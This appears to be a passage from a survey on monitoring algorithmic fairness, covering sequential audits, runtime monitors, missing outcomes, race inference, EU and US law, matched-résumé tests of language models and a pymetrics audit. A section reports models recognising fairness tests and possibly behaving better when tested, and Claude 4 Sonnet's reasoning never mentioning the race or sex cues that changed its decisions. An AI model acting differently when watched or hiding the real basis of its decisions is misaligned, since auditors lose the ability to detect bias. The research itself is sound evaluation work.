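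When the true gap was 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 queries on average. When it was about 9 points, the average was around 2,400, and between a quarter and a third of the audits ended without an answer. The difficulty depends on how far the gap is from the tolerance, and that distance was 12 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Gaps in true positive rates were even harder to detect, with 70% to 80% of audits inconclusive when the gap was about 8 points. It can therefore be almost impossible to distinguish a system slightly over a legal limit from one that complies.

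Audits sometimes took fewer queries when the auditor could see the model's raw scores as well as its yes-or-no answers. For one of the 9-point gaps, the average fell from about 2,350 queries to 710. But a gap in average scores can differ from a gap in decisions, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat these results as a proxy. Their stopping rule also lacks the betting test's proven limit on false alarms.

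### Runtime monitors

Runtime monitors are programs that run alongside a system, such as aircraft software or a computer network, to check its behaviour, and they update their results after every event. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to decisions about people. After each loan decision, for example, the monitor gives a range for the true disparity at a stated level of confidence. The range narrows as decisions accumulate, and each update takes less than a millisecond.

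The calculation assumes that events follow fixed probabilities, so it does not allow for retraining the model. If a bank updates its model in June, the monitor's estimate for July combines data from the old and new models. The bank could restart the monitor with each new version, but it would lose the accumulated data, and it could not do this for a change it did not know about.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, distinguishes pointwise from uniform guarantees for monitors that are checked repeatedly. A pointwise monitor with 95% confidence has at least a 95% chance of giving a correct range at any one moment, so someone who checks it every day will eventually see a wrong one. With a uniform monitor, there is at least a 95% chance that every range it ever gives is correct. Its ranges are wider, but a deployer that watches a live display needs this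 stronger guarantee.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) also presents monitors for populations that change as a result of the decisions. These monitors need much more information. To track the gap between two groups' average credit scores, the monitor must receive each applicant's group and score, the bank's decision and whether the applicant repaid. It must also know how much each repayment or default changes the group's average. A bank might have all this information, but an outside auditor rarely would.

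*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler monitor, which estimates each group's rate from a stream of events and sounds an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. To prevent false alarms in the first few cases, it adds imaginary ones. In a simulated hiring system, it added the equivalent of 24 imaginary applicants per group, half of them successful. If the first three women all fail, the estimated rate for women is 12 out of 27, or 44%, instead of zero.

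The simulated company accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, and with a threshold of 10 points the monitor began to raise constant alarms after about 85 time steps. It raised none for a fair version of the company. These settings do not limit false alarms in general, so a deployer has to choose them by simulation. The method also assumes that one person's case does not affect another's, which is doubtful when applicants compete for a few places. On real records from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, complete outcomes took two years to arrive, and the monitor detected unequal error rates within a month of the first ones.

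*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's newer tool, which lets users write a fairness rule in one line and watch the results on a graph. The group applied it to an EU database of platforms' decisions to study the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. The store's systems moderated more than 90% of Italian and English content automatically throughout the month. For German, the daily figure often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. Perhaps fewer German-speaking moderators work at weekends, in which case the staff rota changed the disparity every few days. The graph cannot confirm this or show whether German speakers were better or worse off when a person made the decision.

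### Investigating an alarm

An alarm means a gap is probably real or has probably grown. To find the cause, an employer can change one part of the process at a time. It can run last year's applications through the current model. If the scores differ from those in the log, the model has changed. If they match, the employer can apply the old cut-off to this year's scores, and then recalculate the final selection rates using last year's approval rates for each group. These tests are possible only if the employer logged applications, scores, cut-offs and each group's approval rates from the start.

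Automated diagnosis is riskier. Roy and colleagues tested a program that checks whether a model relies on proxies, meaning data that stand in for group membership, by altering the suspected proxies and measuring how much the scores change. It classified all 144 test cases correctly when the researchers specified which data to examine and each disparity had only one cause. When they directed it to unrelated data, it failed to identify the model as the cause in all 48 cases where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to errors in the recorded outcomes in the other 12. Nothing in its output indicated that it had examined the wrong data.

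Finding the cause does not settle whether the gap is justified, which still depends on what the job requires.

An alarm also does not identify the people the system harmed. In the betting example, the model has recommended about 150 of 300 people in group A and 120 of 300 in group B by the time the alarm sounds. If the groups were equally qualified, the model should have recommended about 30 more people in group B, but the employer cannot tell from the selection rates which of the 180 rejected people they are.

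## Monitoring when outcomes or group membership are unknown

A deployer can compare error rates between groups only if it knows each person's group and outcome. Many deployers lack one or both for some people, and the records they do have can make an unfair model look fair.

### Outcomes missing for rejected applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank for loans, and 600 in each group would repay. The bank follows its model's recommendations:

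| | Group A | Group B | Does the bank know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 300 | Yes |
| Approved and repaid | 450 | 270 | Yes |
| Rejected | 500 | 700 | Yes |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 150 | 330 | No |

The bank approved 75% of the people in group A who would have repaid (450 of 600) but only 45% of those in group B (270 of 600). It cannot calculate these true positive rates, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. It does know that 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid, which makes the model seem equally accurate for both.

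Calculating true positive rates from approved borrowers alone cannot reveal a gap between groups, because everyone in the calculation got a loan and the rate is therefore 100% for both. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap is always zero when only accepted applicants are counted.

Many lenders instead use reject inference, which means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid, often from the records of approved ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. Suppose the bank estimates that 30% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, which is correct for group A, but the true figure for group B is 47%. The bank would then calculate a true positive rate of 56% for group B, and the gap between the groups would appear to be 19 points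 instead of 30. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion grows with each group's rejection rate multiplied by its average prediction error. The same average error therefore distorts the result more for the group that the bank rejects more often.

The bank could also assume nothing about the people it rejected. If none of them would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, it is 47% for group A and 28% for group B. These ranges are certain to contain the actual rates, but they are too wide to show which group the model favours.

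### Learning from lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges to test a bail model. Researchers can also use differences in leniency to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Among judges who release 60% of defendants, 20% of those released miss court or are rearrested. The figure is 22% for judges who release 70%, and 24% for judges who release 80%. If the trend continues, the figure will reach 28% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the share of all defendants, including those in jail, who would miss court or be rearrested if released.

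Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this method to 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, which 268 judges had decided. They trained an algorithm to predict misconduct without using race, and set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released. No court used the algorithm. For each race, they then estimated two shares by extending the trend across judges:

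| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommended release for 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among those who would not, the estimates imply rates of roughly 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants. Averaged over all defendants, the algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounts for about three quarters of the overall 10.4-point gap in its recommendations.

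Whether this gap counts as discrimination depends on the measure, as in the COMPAS dispute. Arnold and colleagues call it discrimination because the algorithm treats people with the same potential behaviour differently. But they also found that, among defendants with the same recommendation, white defendants tended to have lower misconduct rates than Black defendants. Someone who thinks a fair algorithm should hold everyone to the same standard of risk could cite this as evidence that the algorithm was not too harsh on Black defendants.

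The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants.** New York rotates judges through shifts, and Arnold and colleagues found few differences between the defendants whom lenient and strict judges saw at the same court and time.
- **Judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release.** If lenient judges were also better at persuading people to return to court, the trend would be misleading.
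- **The trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.** No judge released everyone, although some released 85% or more. A straight line gives a gap of 8.6 points, a curve gives 8.0, and a more flexible line gives 7.9.

Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Ignoring the missing outcomes therefore did little harm here, but the judges had released almost three quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were known. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten has no outcomes for the other nine, and ignoring them could do more harm.

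A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), studied a simpler risk score based on 12 facts about a defendant's record and charges. The score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes made the score more accurate but barely changed this gap. To remove the gap, the paper subtracted from each input the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A court that did this might break the law, because the adjustment uses race.

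A later section describes a study that uses similar methods to judge whether bail judges' overrides improve decisions. These methods only work when decision-makers disagree, because if every reviewer follows the same model with the same cut-off, there are no lenient decisions to learn from.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Even a recorded outcome can be misleading if the prediction affected it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and offer them help. If the help works, a student graduates and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. This effect, called performativity, can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. A lender that considers a borrower risky may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

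Performativity can create a false disparity if people respond to the same warning differently for different groups. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 white patients and 100 Black patients as likely to be readmitted, and 60 in each group would be readmitted without extra care. A follow-up appointment halves the risk. If clinicians book one for 90 of the white patients and 50 of the Black patients, about 33 white patients and 45 Black patients will be readmitted. The model's warnings will then seem more accurate for Black patients, although they were equally accurate for both groups and the real disparity was in how often clinicians booked follow-up appointments.

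Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways to monitor a model of this kind. They considered three things a hospital could check, and two sources of data. The hospital could let clinicians decide who gets a follow-up appointment, or it could decide partly at random, with known probabilities:

| What the hospital checks | If clinicians decide | If the hospital randomises |
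|---|---|---|
| Whether high-risk and low-risk predictions are correct often enough on average | Must first study how clinicians decide, and assume that its records include every relevant reason for their choices | Knows each patient's chance of an appointment |
| The same, for each group of patients | The same requirements | The same |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Needs no preliminary study, but makes the same assumption about clinicians' reasons | Needs neither |

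The first two checks correct for performativity by weighting. A patient who had a one in four chance of going without an appointment, and did go without one, counts as four patients because she also stands in for three similar patients who got one. This works only if every kind of patient sometimes gets an appointment and sometimes doesn't. A more accurate model can make this condition harder to meet, because clinicians who trust it may book appointments for almost everyone it flags.

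Feng and colleagues tested the options in 12 simulated settings in which the model suddenly became less accurate. A monitor that ignored performativity was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Among the methods that corrected for performativity, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the drop in accuracy. However, an alarm from this check is harder to interpret, because the model may have been badly calibrated for a small group from the start. Randomising sped up detection when the drop affected patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the drop affected those who did not. Feng and colleagues concluded that the hospital could reasonably check for extreme predictions without randomising.

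Later work asks how to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone deploys a model, then testing whether the two groups' outcomes differ. If s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the minimum number of people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

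N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ 2d²

If the prediction changes the rate from 50% to 40%, N is about 190. For a change from 50% to 49%, it is about 19,200. At these sizes the test would miss the effect about half the time, so reliable detection takes roughly twice as many people. The formula also assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally. If it helped one group and harmed another, the effects could cancel out and go undetected.

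### Inferring race and sex

Monitoring is also difficult when nobody has recorded people's race or sex. Deployers often infer sex from first names, as Jobindex does, and race from surnames and addresses. The standard method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data using Bayes' rule:

probability of a race ∝ share of that race in the population × share of that race with the surname × share of that race living in the area

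Suppose a population is 20% Black and 80% white. A certain surname belongs to 3 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people, and 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's population share by its two rates gives 0.2 × 0.003 × 0.002 = 0.0000012 for Black people and 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000008 for white people. The first figure is 60% of the total, so someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has an estimated 60% probability of being Black.

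Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this assumption can fail for broad categories. For example, the US census category "Asian" includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which covers estimating the race of LinkedIn members, notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people.

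Even perfectly accurate probabilities can give the wrong disparity. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a 60% probability of being Black, another 100 each have a 20% probability, and everyone else is white. The first set therefore contains 60 Black applicants and the second contains 20. An analyst can weight each person, counting someone with a 60% probability as 0.6 of a Black applicant and 0.4 of a white one. Or she can classify everyone above 50% as Black and everyone else as white. The results depend on how the lender's model behaves:

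| How the model behaves | True gap in approval rates | Gap from weighting | Gap from classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets, it approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants | 30 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| It approves 50% of the first set and 80% of the second, regardless of race | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 30 points |

In the first row, weighting hides most of the gap because it treats the Black and white members of each set as if they were approved at the same rate. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.93 when it is 0.63. Weighting gives the correct answer in the second row, where race makes no difference once the analyst knows a person's name and address. Classifying people shrinks the gap in the first row and more than doubles it in the second.

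Weighting tends to understate a disparity whenever one race does worse even among people with the same name and address. McCartan and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The rates at which Black and white voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points, but weighting estimated a gap of only 24.1. Their own method estimated 48.5. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption may hold for a lender whose model never receives names, but not for a recruiter who discriminates by name. A newer method, *ℓBISG* (2026), can estimate race from lists of names common in each group, without a table of how often each name occurs in each race. Analysts can combine it with McCartan and colleagues' correction.

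*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 loans from a US online lending platform that made its decisions automatically, using inferred race and sex because the actual data were missing. If the platform priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups, and loans to men earned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. This suggests that the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk. The audit could not show whether the platform wrongly rejected Black applicants, because rejected applications have no loan outcomes to compare.

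### Alternatives to guessing

The simplest alternative to inferring group membership is to ask people. Their answers are usually more accurate than an inference from a surname, and a deployer can collect them on a separate form so that reviewers do not see them. But people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, so the gap among those who answer may differ from the gap among everyone. A deployer could still use a small set of answers to check how accurate its inferences are.

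Another option is to use a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, that already knows people's race. The deployer sends it a list of decisions and gets back only the approval rate for each group. The deployer never learns any individual's race, but applicants have to trust the third party, and a rate for a very small group could still reveal something about its members.

A deployer can also report a range instead of a single estimate. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) credits Kallus, Mao and Zhou with one way to calculate such a range. In the first row of the table above, the lender approved 62 people in the first set of 60 Black and 40 white applicants, so at least 22 of those approved must be Black. In the second set, all 74 approvals could have gone to white applicants. Applying the same reasoning to both races gives a gap anywhere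 from 68 points in favour of white applicants to 53 points in favour of Black applicants. Names and addresses that identify race more clearly would narrow the range. If the whole range favoured one group, the deployer would know the direction of the gap without assuming why it arose.

### What the law allows

US law makes some of this monitoring harder. As Coots and colleagues explain, lenders may not ask applicants about protected characteristics unless the loan is a mortgage. The same law forbids lenders to discriminate, so they have to show that they treat groups fairly without knowing who belongs to each group. Federal regulators have used BISG in lending cases.

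In the EU, the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Amendments in July 2026, which also delayed the high-risk duties, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The reason given in the preamble is that deployers' actions can also cause bias. Article 4a does not require these organisations to test for bias.

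An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be effective. It must restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The deletion rule could make continuous monitoring difficult, because an employer that deletes applicants' ethnicity after fixing one problem may have no baseline for detecting the next. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data, so an employer could not rely on the article to send applicants' ethnicity to its vendor or to a trusted third party.

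The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of the amendments but listed the wider use of sensitive data among their concerns, according to Mondaq. This concern is reasonable because records of applicants' ethnicity, collected to detect discrimination, can also be used to discriminate. But a deployer that does not collect them may discriminate for years without knowing it.

### Approving some rejected cases at random

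A deployer can obtain the missing outcomes directly by approving a small random sample of rejected cases. Suppose the bank in the first example lends to one in 20 of the people its model rejected, 25 from group A and 35 from group B. If repayment in these samples matched the true rates of 30% and 47%, the bank could estimate with 95% confidence that its true positive rate was between 65% and 88% for group A, and between 38% and 56% for group B. The ranges don't overlap, so 60 loans would be enough to reveal the gap. If each default costs the bank $4,000 and each repaid loan earns it $500, the experiment would cost about $130,000.

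The loans could also harm borrowers, since about 36 of the 60 would default and could be left with debts and a damaged credit record. The other 24 would get affordable loans that the model would have denied them. The bank could limit the harm by offering smaller loans. It could also sample more heavily from people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn less about the applicants with the lowest scores.

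Whether random approval is justified depends on whom a mistake would harm. An employer that interviews a few rejected applicants at random risks little more than recruiters' time. A benefits agency that investigates a few unflagged claims at random can find errors its model missed, but most of the people it investigates will have done nothing wrong. In court, releasing defendants at random could put victims in danger, so comparing lenient and strict judges is a better option where possible.

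Human overrides are not a good substitute for random approval. When a loan officer approves someone the model rejected, the bank learns whether that person repays. But she probably chose the applicant because she expected him to repay, so his repayment record is weak evidence about the applicants whose rejections she let stand. The bank should therefore record which approvals were random and which were the officer's choice.

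## Testing language models with matched applications

In a matched-case test, the tester gives a model two applications that differ only in signs of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. A model that ignores those signs should treat both versions alike, whether or not the applicant would have done the job well. The test therefore doesn't require data on outcomes or on anyone's real race or sex.

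### How the test works

The method comes from field experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the two it was based on. In the first, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. Testing a language model is much cheaper, because the tester can run thousands of applications through it without contacting employers.

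Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of résumés through a model, with these results:

| | Black-named version recommended | Black-named version not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named version recommended** | 450 | 60 |
| **White-named version not recommended** | 35 | 455 |

The model recommends 51% of the white-named versions and 48.5% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.5 points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester needs only the pairs in which the answers differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model recommends only the white-named version, and c the number in which it recommends only the Black-named one. McNemar's test calculates:

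(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here that is 25² ÷ 95, or 6.6. If names had no effect, each of the 95 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the same percentages came from 1,000 white applicants and 1,000 unrelated Black applicants, the z-test described earlier would give 1.12, well below the 1.96 needed.

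Language models can also give different answers to the same file on different runs. This noise adds to b and c about equally, so it does not create a gap on average, but it can mislead a tester who looks only at the spread of scores. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, compared six versions of each file, covering three racial groups and two sexes. In an early draft, they found that the spread across the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same file, and took this for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the range of two, so a model with no bias would produce nearly the same result.

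### Different models, different directions

Anthropic published an early test of language models across many kinds of decision, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a mortgage. They varied the person's stated age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced these differences.

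Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no for each candidate in 24,024 pairs, using real job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. It answered yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points.

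Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' newer training methods reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and their panel includes only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already leaned in the opposite direction, so the direction of bias may depend as much on the developer as on the year. Under either explanation, a result for one model gives deployers weak evidence about its replacement.

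### How the prompt changes the result

Anti-bias instructions work less well in realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés with four different anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

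The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Deleting the diversity language from the description made little difference.

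A reviewer could not have detected the bias from the models' written reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Editing how open models represent race and sex internally reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, but a deployer that rents a model usually has no access to its internal representations.

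Other studies have found almost no bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites a study of 30,384 evaluations that found race and gender effects near zero in clean paired résumés. The study did find small effects for some combinations of model and context, so a deployer should test the full prompt it uses, including the company description and the selection rule.

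### Scoring against ranking

Some studies ask a model to score one person at a time, and others ask it to rank several. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared the two approaches using 600 requests for financial help and 14 models. When the models rated each request separately from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and also scored Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.07 positions below white claimants and showed no clear difference between Black and white claimants. Lukk argues that this difference in format explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

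The reversal did not appear in a later test on hiring, lending and medical triage. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the lending and triage data were not. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or sex. A tester who always lists one group first could therefore mistake the effect of order for bias.

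### How the file signals group membership

A name is a weak signal of race, and it can also suggest social class. Tamkin and colleagues found smaller effects of race when the model had to infer it from a name than when the prompt stated it. But adding stronger signals may also change what the file suggests about the applicant's abilities.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where these identity cues had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third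 to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A test that changed only names would have missed the effect of the descriptions. Whether that effect counts as bias is less clear, because an employer might have a legitimate reason to prefer someone described as a "business leader".

Location can also signal race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. It paired each application with a second version set in a mostly white area of the same city region. Three of the models denied the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, with denial rates of 54.7% for the minority-area version and 34.0% for the white-area version.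 The prompts stated the minority share of the local population outright, which makes this a severe test. The paired areas could also differ slightly in relative income, so race may not explain the whole gap.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it gave more reasons for the minority-area version in 12 of 15 comparisons. An applicant may have to address each reason before reapplying, so a test that compares only approvals can miss unequal treatment. Anti-bias instructions did not reliably narrow the gaps in this study either, and sometimes widened them.

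### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better during the test than in use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never when they had seen only one application. The models gave this answer much more often when the question was multiple-choice, but they also chose "fairness test" for 74% of requests that contained no contrast between groups, so the options probably suggested the answer.

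It is less clear whether recognising a test changes models' decisions. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the appeals differed only in names signalling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Models may suppress a bias when they detect a test, or they may treat otherwise identical applications equally. Vohra and Ravikiran's study suggests the second explanation, because models also gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Part of Lukk's larger gap may also be noise, because he averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random differences do not cancel out in such an average.

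A tester can avoid much of the problem by sending the two versions in separate requests or by mixing them with applications of varying quality.

### Repeating the test at every update

A deployer can keep a fixed set of matched pairs and run it whenever the model, prompt or cut-off changes, and also on a schedule if the supplier does not announce updates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind designed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write résumés with no signs of identity, then add one signal at a time, such as age, sex or disability. The set includes unqualified candidates, so the test can show whether a signal helps weak applicants as well as hurting strong ones. Software then marks each result as pass, investigate or fail.

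In a demonstration with 100 candidates and five jobs, the group signals did not change scores or shortlists enough to cause concern. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave some borderline results, including one for the neutral version, which had no group signal. A borderline result may therefore reflect a weakness in the ranking itself.

The set needs to be large. If names change the answer in 9.5% of pairs, as in the first example, a tester needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.5 percentage points, and about 7,400 for a gap of one point. Collecting that much data on real applicants from a small group could take years.

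Even then, a newly significant result does not prove that an update caused the bias. Suppose the old model favoured only the white name in 40 of 1,000 pairs and only the Black name in 38, while the new model's figures are 60 and 35. Only the new model's gap is statistically significant. But if the two sets of results are independent, the 2.3-point increase in the gap could still be due to chance. The tester should compare the two models' answers pair by pair, and add more pairs if the result is unclear.

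A tester can also plant a known bias to see whether the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions, but could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.05 from zero. The tester should also confirm that every group gets equally strong applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

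A fixed set also becomes less useful if a developer tunes its model to pass, so Morla and colleagues keep some of their files secret.

### Testing individual decisions

The same idea can identify which real applicants a model may have treated unfairly. The census study by Barach, described earlier, also measured how much sex, race and age changed each person's score:

shift = actual score − score with the favoured groups' traits

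One person in the data scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 and passed with those traits. This difference of about 38 points changes the decision, so the method flags the case for review.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people whom the model rejected because of these traits, while choosing cases by group membership would find 6% of them. This advantage matters less than it seems, because the two scores already identify every such person. These cases make up only 0.9% of all decisions, so a reviewer could go straight to them.

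A deployer that flags cases by the size of the shift must also choose a threshold. Barach found that a threshold tuned on one distribution worked poorly on another, though he gives no figures. He recommends calibrating the threshold for each deployment. The control charts described earlier had the same problem.

Barach tested simple statistical models that receive sex, race and age as separate fields. Applying the method to a language model would be harder, because a CV can reveal group membership through a name, a college or a club. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges even without names to signal race. A tester would have to rewrite every detail that signals group membership without changing the applicant's qualifications, and repeat each request to separate bias from random variation in the model's answers.

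### What matched cases miss

Matched cases show how a model responds to the signals the tester changes, so they detect disparate treatment better than disparate impact. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break and recommends everyone else. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, it recommends 70% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. But changing the name on a résumé never changes the recommendation, so b and c are both zero and the model passes the test. The deployer has to monitor results for real applicants to find this disparity.

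The test also cannot measure how reviewers use the model's advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people shown biased résumé recommendations often followed them.

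## What audits of deployed systems have found and missed

A rule like the career-break one in the last example shows up only in the records of real applicants, which outsiders rarely see. Researchers obtained such records for two audits published in 2026, one of a private hiring vendor and one of a public employment agency. In both audits, the overall figures looked fair, but some of the detailed figures did not.

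### Pymetrics, position by position

The data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the research. Its own researchers had earlier compared recommendation rates across all positions combined and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under the US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined the positions. They then applied the test for adverse impact explained earlier to each position separately:

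| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | The same, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data to test. Among those, 136 showed adverse impact on Black applicants before the correction and 82 after it. About four of the 82 could still be due to chance.

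The 82 positions received 25.87% of the applications that Black applicants submitted, or about 40,000. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate it recommended the most successful group, another 11,513 of those applications, nearly three in ten, would have passed. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figure was 29,320.

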